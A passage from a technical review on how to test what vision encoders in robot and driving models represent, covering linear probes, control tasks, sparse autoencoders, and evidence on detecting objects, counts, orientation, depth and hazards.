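Any result below chance scores 0. Suppose a probe is right 90 per cent of the time. On a two-way question, where guessing gives 50 per cent, it scores (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. On a five-way question, such as counting from zero to four people, guessing gives 20 per cent and the score is (0.90 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.875. The correction for guessing matters more for weaker probes. An accuracy of 50 per cent scores 0 on the two-way question but 0.375 on the five-way one.

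The formula doesn't account for the size of the test. Theodoridis and colleagues used 100 test images for each two-way question at each distance. If a probe gets 90 of 100 right, the lower limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 83 per cent, or 0.65 after correction. The researchers calculated these lower limits for all their results, and the overall patterns held.

### How averaging can hide a position

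The simplest way to pool is to average all the patches, but this can erase the fact being tested. For example, if a patch showing one of the truck's indicators has features *p* when the lamp is lit and *q* when it is unlit, the average of the two patches is (*p* + *q*)/2 when the left lamp is on and (*q* + *p*)/2 when the right lamp is on. These are the same vector, so no classifier can tell from the average which lamp is on.

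Region pooling avoids this by averaging the left and right parts separately and joining the two averages end to end. The left-lamp image then gives [*p*, *q*] and the right-lamp image gives [*q*, *p*]. A probe that applies weights *w* to the first half and −*w* to the second gets *w·p − w·q* for the left-lamp image and the negative of that for the right-lamp image, so it can separate them as long as *w* distinguishes lit lamps from unlit ones. The same encoder could therefore fail the indicator test with averaged features and do well with region-pooled ones.

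Averaging also dilutes small objects. If a fingertip changes only one patch out of 196, the average moves by just 1/196 of that change. The effect may be larger in practice because a vision transformer mixes information between patches, but a small hand still affects the average less than a larger object would. A wrist camera partly solves this problem because the gripper stays in roughly the same part of the image, so a developer can pool just the patches around it.

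Keeping every patch would avoid these problems, but at 196 patches of 1,152 numbers, each image would have 225,792 features, and the probe would have only a few hundred images to learn from. Theodoridis and colleagues ruled this out because storing the features from dozens of layers in six models would have taken too much space.

### When a good score misleads

A high score might reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the features represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's features. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained identical probes to predict those tags. The random tags were unrelated to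 grammar, so a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's tag. They called predicting the random tags a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on parts of speech, but the network could have memorised many of its answers. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech. These results are a good reason to start with a linear probe.

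Images need a different control task, because photographs don't recur the way words do. If each photograph has its own random label, the probe will score at chance on new photographs whatever it has memorised, so the comparison is uninformative. A developer could instead give each kitchen a random label and test on new photographs of the same kitchens. A high score would show that the probe can recognise kitchens, which is a problem if hands appear mostly in some of them. This control is most useful for images from a robot's logs. In a counterfactual set, every kitchen appears both with and without the hand, so recognising the kitchen doesn't help the probe detect the hand.

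An untrained encoder is another useful baseline. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on features from ELMo's best trained layer and 96.3 per cent on features from an untrained network that took ELMo's basic word vectors as input. If they had reported only the first figure, readers might have credited ELMo's training with far more than it contributed.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity for assuming that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone, since the features may help with the random task too. Hewitt and Liang's results lend this some support. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), and they suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell words apart. A control score therefore depends on the features as well as the probe. *Understanding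 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks but treats low selectivity as inconclusive rather than as proof that the features lack the information.

Some facts are quantities, such as the distance from a hand to the gripper. For these, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares the probe's error with that of probes trained on shuffled values:

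*error reduction = 1 − (probe's error / control's error)*

If a probe's distance estimates are off by 2 centimetres on average and the shuffled control's are off by 8, the error reduction is 0.75. A probe that does no better than its control scores 0.

Even a selective probe may be relying on a cue that only correlates with the fact. In a robot's recordings, hands might appear mostly at the end of a task, when someone collects the finished item, so a probe could do well by detecting that the task is nearly over. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its probes separate successful internal states from failed ones, but states early in a chain of reasoning lead to success more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control trains new probes on labels shuffled among states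 at the same position. These probes can use position but nothing else, and all 50 of the original probes outperformed them. A robot developer could run the same control by shuffling the "hand" labels among frames from the same stage of the task.

Counterfactual images remove most such cues, but some are hard to separate from the fact. Theodoridis and colleagues found that probes were slightly more accurate at counting traffic barrels than at counting pedestrians, and suggested that this was because the barrels always stood in a neat row while the pedestrians could overlap. If so, a probe might be able to infer the number of barrels from the length of the row without counting them.

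The researchers also compared the weights of different probes. In most models, the probes for the presence of a pedestrian and of a barrel had fairly similar weights, which they took as evidence that both had learned a general concept of presence. For a robot that must treat a hand differently from a sponge, the same result would be a warning that its "hand" probe might partly be detecting the presence of any object in front of the gripper. The test set should therefore include other objects in the hand's place, such as a sponge, a sleeve or an empty glove.

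Finally, a probe trained on simulated images might rely on something specific to the simulator. When Theodoridis and colleagues tried their pedestrian probes on 168 real street photographs, accuracy ranged from 82 to 98 per cent depending on the model. They didn't repeat the test for left-right position because they had no comparable photographs. They also didn't repeat it for the direction a pedestrian was facing, because the probes had already done poorly on that in simulation.

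### When a probe fails

A failed probe shows only that the fact is not linearly readable from those pooled features. A linear probe may be able to read two facts separately but not their combination. Suppose one feature, *h*, is 1 when a hand is to the right of the gripper and −1 when it is to the left, and another, *k*, does the same for a knife. To detect whether the hand and the knife are on the same side, a linear probe would need *w₁h + w₂k + b* to be positive when both are on the right and when both are on the left. Adding those two scores cancels the weights and leaves 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. The score must also be negative in the two opposite-side cases, which also add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, but a network with one small hidden layer easily could.

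The truck's indicators are a real example. In Theodoridis and colleagues' short-distance tests, probes on the averaged features scored close to 0 throughout the vision encoder, then their scores rose sharply to about 0.9 within one or two layers of the language model. The language model received the image only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained the information in a form that a probe on averaged features could not use.

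Before concluding that an encoder doesn't represent a hand, a developer should try region pooling, other layers, sharper images and more training data. The developer should also try a small nonlinear probe with a control task. If this probe succeeds where the linear probe failed, and does much better on the real task than on the control task, the information is probably present in a more complicated form. If all of these attempts fail on images in which a person can easily see the hand, the developer has good reason to suspect the encoder.

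### Sparse autoencoders

Probes test only the facts that someone thought to list. A developer might test for hands, knives and hot pans and never consider steam, a reflection of a hand in an oven door, or a child's drawing of a face on the fridge. Developers can use sparse autoencoders to search an encoder's features for patterns without a list.

The individual numbers in a feature vector are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to both mobile phones and rulers. A common explanation is that networks store more patterns than they have numbers, by spreading each pattern over many numbers and letting the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites each feature vector *z* as a much longer list of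 activations *a*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list:

*a = ReLU(W(z − c))*

*ẑ = Va + c*

Here *W* and *V* are tables of learned weights, *c* is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in *a* belongs to one component, and the matching column of *V* is the pattern which that component adds to the rebuilt vector *ẑ*. Training needs no labels. In the simplest version it minimises

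*‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)*

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises activity. A larger *λ* leaves fewer components active. Another common version, TopK, keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, instead of using the penalty to control how many components are active.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used a variant of this method on DINOv2. They learned 32,000 components from 1.4 million images and described each patch, originally 768 numbers, with about eight active components. This reproduced a little over 88 per cent of the variation in the features. The rest goes into an error term, which *From What to How* (2025) includes explicitly in its decomposition of CLIP's features. If the pattern for a hand beside a gripper is in that error term, a developer won't find it by examining the components. Fel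 and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs. A robot developer would do better to include frames from the robot's own cameras, since an autoencoder is unlikely to learn components for scenes that are rare in its training data.

### Naming the components

A trained autoencoder provides thousands of unnamed components. Researchers usually start by looking for what the images that activate a component most strongly have in common. For CLIP, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) names components automatically by matching them to words from a large vocabulary. The method doesn't work directly on DINOv2, which has no text encoder.

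Language models can also suggest names for components and help test those names. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, divided images into a four-by-four grid and had one model write a caption for each square. A second model received the captions and activations for each square of five images that strongly activated a component, and proposed a name for it. The second model then used that name to predict the activations in ten other images, five of which activated the component strongly. The component's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

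Across autoencoders trained on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The same autoencoders captured 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in the features, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that people can understand the components. Some of the low scores may be due to the captions, because a short description of a square leaves out much of what is in it. Scores from human volunteers correlated with the model's at 0.62, but the comparison covered only 14 images.

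*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports better results. It scores each CLIP unit and autoencoder component by how similar its most activating images are to one another. The best CLIP unit scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder components scored between 0.57 and 1. When people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. But those high scores describe only the best components, and a developer has to deal with all of them. Chiaburu and colleagues found that average scores on the same measure did not exceed 0.11 for autoencoders trained on individual patches.

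The measure itself may also be unreliable. Klotz and colleagues applied several popular quality measures to trained autoencoders, an untrained autoencoder and random activations. The image-similarity score hardly distinguished between them, and another measure rated the untrained autoencoder above the trained ones. Two measures they designed passed the test. One compares when a component is active with the labels people gave the images. The other uses counterfactual pairs to check whether a component turns on when, say, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted, and off when the spots disappear.

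An autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one component for stripes and another for bellies, so Klotz and colleagues let up to three components together stand for one label. Even then, every autoencoder did much worse than linear probes trained directly on CLIP's features for bird photographs. Making the autoencoder larger didn't reliably help. With the TopK version, matches to the bird labels kept improving up to 2,048 components, but the response to actual changes in the image peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply.

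Where a component is active can also mislead developers about what it represents. Fel and colleagues found DINOv2 components that were active almost everywhere except on a particular object, such as a rabbit, but became inactive when the researchers masked that object. Someone looking at a heat map of the rabbit component would probably label it "background", even though its activity depends on the rabbit. Three other components were active across the whole dataset and indicated only whether a patch lay at the left, right or bottom of the image.

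In CLIP, the patch that most strongly activates a concept may not contain it. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected three encoders to a language model whose components already had names, and checked whether the patch that most strongly activated an object's component lay on that object. It did in 93 per cent of cases with DINOv2, 70 per cent with I-JEPA (an image-based relative of V-JEPA) and 20 per cent with CLIP. These figures depend on the language model, and CLIP did better with larger ones but still trailed DINOv2. This complicates region pooling for robot developers because, with CLIP, a high score from the patches around the gripper is weak evidence that the hand is there rather than elsewhere in the picture.

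Given these problems, *Position* (2025) sensibly argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for known ones. A developer might notice that one component responds to steam over a pan, build a set of matched images with and without steam, and train a linear probe to check. Finding no such component would be much weaker evidence about what the encoder represents, because information about steam may be split among several components or left in the error term.

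### Simpler tests

A zero-shot text query tests for a fact without training anything or examining the network's internals. With CLIP or SigLIP, the developer encodes an image and two descriptions, such as "a gripper with a hand beside it" and "an empty gripper", and checks which description's features are closer to the image's. With a full vision-language model, the developer can ask about the image directly. A correct answer shows that the model can connect the fact with words. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the encoder missed the fact, because the model may have failed to use what the encoder represented.

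A detection test is even more direct. The developer shows the system labelled images and counts missed hands and false alarms. This measures the detector's overall performance but doesn't show which stage caused a miss. It also requires a system that reports detections, which a policy like π0.7 does not. For such a policy, the developer would have to add a detector to the encoder, which amounts to a more elaborate probe, or watch whether the arm stops, which tests perception and control together.

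| Method | What a good result shows | What a poor result leaves open | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The chosen fact is linearly readable at that layer | Whether the fact is there in another form | Hundreds of matched images per answer | Features at the chosen layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features contain a pattern that nobody had listed | Whether a missing pattern is split up or in the error term | Many unlabelled images, a GPU, and people's time to name and check components | Features at the chosen layer |
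| Zero-shot text query | The model connects the fact with words | Whether the fact is there but not linked to words | Labelled images and careful wording | A matching text encoder, or a way to ask questions |
| Detection test | The system finds the object in those images | Which stage failed | Labelled images from the operating domain | The system's outputs |

Training a probe or an autoencoder takes little computing power by the standards of AI research. A two-way linear probe on a SigLIP vector has 1,153 parameters. A basic autoencoder with 32,000 components for DINOv2's 768 features has about 49 million, and researchers have trained autoencoders on CLIP with a single A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. Collecting and checking the images is likely to take more effort than the training.

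Limited access can be a bigger obstacle. A developer who builds on an open encoder can run all four tests if the encoder has a matching text model for the query. A factory that buys a finished robot may only be able to observe its movements. If the arm fails to stop for a dummy hand, the factory knows the robot is unsafe in that situation, but it needs the manufacturer's help to find out which stage failed.

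## Which objects and spatial facts are reliably represented?

Researchers who probe current encoders can usually tell whether a familiar object is present if it is close to the camera. They can count objects less reliably, and often struggle to read which direction an object faces, even at five metres. The most detailed evidence comes from Theodoridis and colleagues, who varied one fact at a time in simulated traffic scenes and probed every stage of each model.

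### Six models, eight questions

Theodoridis and colleagues chose six vision-language models with fewer than four billion parameters, because larger ones would not run on the computers in cars. Three were general-purpose models: Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, which have SigLIP 2 encoders, and InternVL3.5, which has an InternViT encoder. Two were versions of the spatial reasoning model VST, one with an extra stage of reinforcement learning. The sixth, DriveFusionQA, had extra training on driving.

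The researchers asked whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was present, and how many of either there were, from zero to four. They also asked which side of the road a pedestrian was on, which of a truck's indicators was lit, and whether a pedestrian or a bicycle was heading left or right. The objects were 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres away, but the side-of-road images started at 10 metres because a pedestrian any closer was out of the frame.

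The table below gives the range of accuracy, in per cent, across the six models at the shortest distance. The encoder probes used features averaged over the whole image, which makes questions about left and right harder to answer.

| Fact | Guessing | Probe, end of encoder | Probe, end of language model | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50 | 93–100 | 95–100 | 87–100 |
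| Barrel present | 50 | 94–99 | 100 | 82–100 |
| Number of pedestrians | 20 | 61–74 | 82–89 | 76–87 |
| Number of barrels | 20 | 74–95 | 96–98 | 74–91 |
| Side of the road | 50 | 63–74 | 98–100 | 63–100 |
| Lit indicator | 50 | 53–58 | 89–100 | 50–100 |
| Pedestrian's direction | 50 | 56–71 | 61–67 | 45–53 |
| Bicycle's direction | 50 | 70–86 | 75–87 | 38–50 |

### Presence and number

Up to 20 metres, the probes for presence were almost perfect from the middle of the encoder onwards. From 30 metres they did worse, especially for barrels. At that distance a barrel filled only 34 by 43 pixels of a 1,920-by-1,080 image, while a pedestrian filled 49 by 92. The researchers suggest that the models had also seen far fewer barrels than pedestrians in training, which could have made barrels harder to detect.

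Counts were only partly readable at the end of the encoder and became clearer in the middle of the language model. For Ovis2.5 at 10 metres, chance-corrected accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.88 within four layers of the language model. In Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, the scores dipped at the projector but recovered later, so the projector made the count harder to read without destroying it.

Counting matters for a robot that must check that both of a worker's hands are clear before it moves. A VLA's language model might work out the count, but a smaller policy that takes features straight from the encoder would have to learn to count from robot data.

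### Left, right and facing

When the researchers averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, probes on the encoder identified almost perfectly which side of the road a nearby pedestrian was on. The encoder had preserved the layout of the scene, and the language model then converted that layout into an explicit left or right, even at some of the longer distances.

The truck's indicators were harder. With left and right treated separately, the encoder probes reached chance-corrected scores of about 0.85 for Ovis2.5 and 0.73 for Qwen3-VL at five metres, and the other models scored lower. From 20 metres, the encoder's output contained too little information for the language model to recover the answer.

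Direction of travel was the least reliably represented fact. At five metres, the middle layers of the Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL encoders contained some information about which way a pedestrian faced, but it was harder to read from later layers. The bicycle's direction was easier to read at short range, perhaps because a bicycle is larger when seen from the side, but scores were close to zero at 20 metres and beyond. The researchers attribute most of the loss at close range to the language model, which did not turn the encoder's spatial layout into a clear left or right. In InternVL3.5, the projector also lost much of the information.

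None of the six models answered the direction questions better than chance. For the bicycle, this was largely a failure to use information the models had encoded, since probes on the last layer identified the direction correctly 75 to 87 per cent of the time. A kitchen robot faces a similar problem when it must tell whether a knife's handle or its blade points towards someone.

VST and DriveFusionQA showed broadly the same pattern as the general-purpose models, so specialised training had not solved these problems. But the study did not include the model they were developed from, so it can't show how much that training changed.

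Researchers disagree about whether the encoder or the language model causes more spatial errors. *Sophon* (2026) found that linear probes on CLIP's features answered spatial questions about simple drawings with 85 to 97 per cent accuracy, while LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, scored 41 to 48 per cent on the same images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found the opposite in its tests, with spatial facts weaker in the visual features than in the answers. It notes that only 0.2 per cent of the captions in LAION-2B, a dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, describe spatial arrangements.

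Part of the disagreement may come from which layers and patches each team examined. In *Sophon*, spatial information was clearest in CLIP's fifth to seventh layers and weaker by the last. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that information about an object's position also spreads into the background patches around it. A developer who probes only the last layer, or only the patches that cover the object, could underestimate what the encoder represents.

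### How distance affects the results

Theodoridis and colleagues attribute most of the loss with distance to the encoder, because the gap between near and far objects first appears there. Averaging may explain some of the loss, since a pedestrian at 30 metres covers about 0.2 per cent of the image and so barely changes the average. For pedestrians at 50 metres, Ovis2.5's presence score rose by 32 per cent between the first and last layers of the language model, so, as with the indicators, the encoder had passed on more than the probe could detect from the averaged features. But distant objects were still harder to detect than near ones at the end of every model.

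The images contained enough information for people to do better. An earlier study by the same group, *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), tested 23 volunteers, nine small models and one model with 78 billion parameters on similar questions. In real street photographs, the volunteers judged which way someone was walking with 92 per cent accuracy. The models scored between 48 and 52 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and did no better when the person was only five metres away.

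When the models failed to detect a distant pedestrian, they tended to answer "No" or "Zero". They were almost always right on simulated empty roads, so most of their errors were missed pedestrians, which are more dangerous than false detections. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "No" so often that it scored 17 per cent on whether a simulated pedestrian was present, yet it was the best of the small models at counting pedestrians.

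For a robot, an object's size in pixels is more useful than its distance in metres. Suppose a camera's view of a workbench is one metre wide and the policy receives an image 448 pixels wide. A hand 9 centimetres wide and 18 long then covers about 40 by 80 pixels. That is slightly smaller than the pedestrian at 30 metres, where presence was already becoming harder to read. The hand would fill a larger share of the frame, so averaging would dilute it less, but a single finger would be only seven or eight pixels wide.

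### Checks on the probes

Theodoridis and colleagues checked in three ways whether the probes had learned the intended facts. The first was the weight comparison described earlier. Like the two presence probes, the pairs for counting and for left-right position generally had more similar weights than probes for different kinds of fact. The weights of the two direction probes had a low similarity, at most 0.20 on a scale where vectors pointing the same way score 1, which fits these probes' poor accuracy.

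As a second check, the researchers steered each model by adding a probe's weights to the language model's activations, or subtracting them, while the model described an image. In at least 94 per cent of valid cases, this added a pedestrian or barrel to the description or removed one. It changed the described side of the road in at least 88 per cent of cases and the described lit indicator in at least 77 per cent. Steering changed counts less consistently, and in DriveFusionQA only 3 of 38 attempts changed the number of pedestrians. It did not work for direction.

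These success rates are somewhat generous because the researchers tried several steering strengths on each image and counted a success if any worked. They also intervened in the language model, not the encoder. The results are good evidence that the models use these directions when describing a scene, but they don't show that a robot policy would.

The researchers also tried the probes on real photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset, with people about five metres away. The presence probes transferred well, as described earlier. The counting probes were right on 62 to 90 per cent of 52 photographs, depending on the model. All the photographs appear to include pedestrians. If so, the presence test measured how often the probes missed someone, but not how often they reported a person who wasn't there.

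### Can an encoder represent an angle?

The poor results for direction seem to conflict with those of Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*. They rotated pictures in one-degree steps and trained linear regressors to estimate the angle from the features of CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL's encoder. The average error was below three degrees, even when the rotated part was a disc only 16 to 18 pixels across.

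Gopinath and colleagues kept the features of every patch instead of averaging them, which preserves far more detail. They also trained and tested each regressor on rotations of the same picture. Because the training set included 80 per cent of the angles, most test images were nearly identical to a training image only a degree away. The regressor could therefore succeed by interpolating between training images, without any general representation of angle. The experiment does show that CLIP's features change in an orderly way when a very small part of the image turns.

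Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, set a harder test using photographs of 73 products on a turntable. They tested each probe on objects that were absent from its training data. The probe's input was the difference between the encoder's features for two views. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored about 98 at detecting whether the object had turned, but only 28 to 30 at judging whether the turn was small, medium or large, and 15 to 20 at choosing the exact angle from nine options. Human volunteers judged the rough size of the turn correctly 89 per cent of the time, or about 83 on the same scale.

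A turntable reveals new sides of an object, whereas Gopinath and colleagues' rotations only tilt the picture, and tilt may well be easier to represent. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that linear probes could estimate the tilt of handwritten characters better than chance with every encoder tested, even for scripts outside the training set. A robot that must measure how far an unfamiliar tool has turned towards a person should rely on its encoder for no more than a rough estimate.

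### Depth and viewpoint

In 2024 Banani and colleagues published Probe3D, which tests whether encoders trained on flat images capture three-dimensional shape. One test checks whether the features of a point on an object, such as the tip of a spout, remain recognisable from another angle. *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's paper introducing the encoder of that name, uses this test and linear probes that estimate the distance to each part of a room.

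| Encoder | Typical depth error indoors | Points matched between views |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 31 cm | 64% |
| DINOv2 | 37 cm | 60% |
| SigLIP 2 | 49 cm | 49% |
| Perception Encoder (core model) | 59 cm | 40% |

The ranking favours Meta's own self-supervised encoders, and the DINOv3 model tested has seven billion parameters, far more than the encoders in most robots. But an independent study, *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), supports the general order. It also found DINOv3's features the most stable across viewpoints, with CLIP behind the DINO family. This raises a concern for VLA developers, who mostly choose image-text encoders like CLIP.

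Even the smallest of these depth errors is far too large for a gripper. A dedicated depth network does better than a linear probe, but the one in *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026), built on a smaller DINOv3, still had a typical error of about 25 centimetres on the same indoor dataset. Those photographs show whole rooms, so errors on a workbench should be smaller, but these figures are no reason to expect millimetre accuracy.

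Depth estimates can also rely on an object's height in the picture, because objects on a floor or road usually appear higher the farther away they are. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tested for this shortcut by swapping the two objects in questions such as "Is A nearer than B?" and measuring how the models' internal states changed. The models' representations of "farther" and "higher" partly overlapped. A robot that relies on the same shortcut might judge a jar on a high shelf to be farther away than it is.

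Robots often combine several cameras, but *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the surface directions probes read from DINOv2 were inconsistent between viewpoints. A robot's front and wrist cameras could therefore imply different tilts for the same tray. Training an encoder on several viewpoints can help. *SPA* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder by requiring its features to support a reconstruction of the scene's colours and depths from several viewpoints. It outperformed earlier encoders at estimating the camera's position.

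### CLIP-blind pairs and newer encoders

Concern about what image-text encoders miss goes back largely to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encoded almost identically (similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 did not (similarity below 0.6). The paper called these "CLIP-blind pairs". In one pair, a dog faced left in one picture and right in the other.

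They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs. People answered 95.7 per cent correctly, while most of the vision-language models did worse than guessing. The researchers also sorted the differences into nine types, including orientation, number and viewpoint, and asked CLIP-style models to match 15 pairs of each type to captions. The original CLIP matched 19 per cent of the pairs, and a version of SigLIP matched 38 per cent. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two types, colour and an object's state. On orientation, no model matched more than 27 per cent.

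The researchers chose these pairs because CLIP fails on them, so the scores can't show how often CLIP misses such details in ordinary scenes. The scores also depend on a single vector that summarises the whole image. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that comparing such a vector with a caption's cannot capture location, spatial relationships or negation correctly, whatever the training data. A VLA usually receives the patch features instead, which may contain more information. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) likewise argues that poor matching doesn't prove that CLIP's features lack the information. Still, the language models that used CLIP's patch features tended to fail on the same types of difference, so the weakness was not confined to the summary vector.

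Retraining has brought uneven gains. *un²CLIP* (2025) used an image generator to retrain CLIP to keep more visual detail. The retrained model matched 33 per cent of pairs correctly, up from 19 per cent, but it got none of the 15 orientation pairs right, down from two.

Newer encoders are better overall, partly because they accept higher-resolution images. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) connected different encoders to the same language model. On questions about text in photographs, CLIP scored 33 and SigLIP 2 scored 38 with images 224 pixels wide. A version of SigLIP 2 scored 48 with 512-pixel images. On a test of whether named objects were in the picture, CLIP and SigLIP 2 both scored 89 at 224 pixels. For a robot that must detect small objects, a higher resolution may therefore help more than a newer encoder.

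The training objective matters too. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports better counting results with AIMv2, an encoder trained to predict parts of images as well as text, than with other encoders in the same kind of model.

### Glass, hidden objects and contact

There is much less evidence about some objects a household robot handles, such as drinking glasses. Theodoridis and colleagues' scenes contain only opaque objects: people, barrels, trucks and bicycles. A drinking glass mostly shows whatever is behind it, so good results for a barrel are weak evidence that an encoder represents a glass at the edge of a table.

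Scores were lower for counting pedestrians, who could overlap, than for counting barrels, which may mean that partly hidden objects are represented less reliably. But pedestrians and barrels also differ in size and shape, and the researchers did not vary how much of a person was hidden. A developer could test the effect of hiding part of an object by photographing a dummy hand with a quarter, half and three-quarters of it behind a box.

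Unusual views of household objects have received more attention, and one common test, ObjectNet, uses images of these objects in odd positions and settings. Meta found that a linear classifier on DINOv3's features scored much higher on this test than one on DINOv2's, higher than one on SigLIP 2's, and slightly lower than one on Perception Encoder's. Perception Encoder was the worst of the four at estimating depth, so the encoder that best identifies an oddly placed object may be poor at locating it.

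Contact is even harder to detect. At 448 pixels across a one-metre view, each pixel covers more than two millimetres, so a blade touching a finger and one a millimetre above it can look the same. None of the depth tests above comes close to resolving a one-millimetre gap. The gripper may also hide the point of contact from the camera. A robot that must detect when it touches someone needs a force or touch sensor as well as a camera.

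### Which facts can be read, and when

| Fact | When it is readable | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar object present | Almost perfectly up to 20 m in simulated streets; less well from 30 m | Strong for pedestrians and barrels; real photographs only at about 5 m |
| Number of objects, up to four | Partly in the encoder, better in the language model; worse with distance | Moderate; only 52 real photographs |
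| Left or right position | Almost perfectly at short range if the tester keeps the two sides apart | Strong in simulation; no matched real scenes |
| Small detail, such as a lit indicator | At 5 m in the better encoders; not from 20 m | Moderate; simulation only |
| Direction something faces | Partly at 5 to 10 m, better for bicycles than for people | Moderate; models' answers on real photographs are also at chance |
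| Tilt within the picture | Within 3° for a picture the probe has already seen; above chance for new characters | Moderate; few images or simple shapes |
| Turn of an unfamiliar object | Whether it turned, almost perfectly; how far, poorly | Moderate; 73 objects and three models |
| Depth | To within tens of centimetres indoors, best with DINOv3 | Strong for the ranking of encoders; weak for workbench distances |
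| Oddly placed household object | Best with Perception Encoder and DINOv3 | Moderate; tests of naming, not of location |
| Partly hidden object | Probably less well than one in full view | Weak; indirect evidence from counting |
| Transparent object | Unknown | No direct evidence from these studies |
| Contact | Unlikely from a single ordinary camera image | Weak; inferred from depth errors and pixel size |

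## How well are hazards and actions represented?

Hazards are harder to test for than objects. To test whether an encoder represents a knife, a tester can photograph a bench with and without one. A hazard such as a knife moving towards a hand involves a relation between two things that changes over time, and whether it ends in an injury depends partly on what the robot does next. Researchers can read some information about change over time from current encoders and robot policies, but there is much weaker evidence that a policy's features separate dangerous scenes from merely unusual ones.

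### From an object to a hazard

A single image can show how far a knife is from a hand, but not how fast the gap is closing. If the knife is 20 centimetres away and the gap is closing at half a metre per second, the blade will reach the hand in 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 seconds, but if the knife is moving away, it won't reach the hand at all. The robot's joint sensors measure the speed of its own arm, but the robot needs at least two frames to find the speed of the hand.

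Even if an encoder's features contain position and direction of movement separately, a linear probe may not be able to detect an approach. A knife moving right is approaching a hand if it is to the left of the hand, but moving away if it is to the right. The probe can detect the approach only if the network has already combined position and direction, just as it can detect that a hand and a knife are on the same side only if the network has already combined their positions.

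A developer could test for this by filming a gripper as it carries a blunt blade towards a dummy hand, then playing the clip backwards. Both versions contain the same frames, so a probe can tell them apart only by the order of the frames. Repeating the test with a spoon would show whether the probe detects the hazard or just any approaching object.

People also disagree about when a hazard begins. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two people mark the key moments in videos of household robots. On average, their marks were 1.1 seconds apart for when an action first headed towards danger, 0.8 seconds apart for the point of no return and 1.9 seconds apart for the impact. The researchers had 238 of the 438 videos labelled again to settle disagreements about timing or category. This uncertainty limits how precisely anyone can measure whether a model detects a hazard before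 the harm.

### Can models warn in time?

HomeSafe-Bench tests whether vision-language models can watch a robot and give a warning before it does damage. In one clip, a robot puts a sealed plastic container into a microwave. Pu and colleagues collected causes of accidents using a language model and US hospital injury records. They made the clips with Google's video generator Veo 3.1 or in a household simulator. A warning counts as timely if it comes after the action first heads towards danger and at least 0.2 seconds before the point of no return.

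| Model | Warned at some point | Warned too early | Warned in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97% | 54% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 67% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89% | 47% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75% | 38% | 14% |

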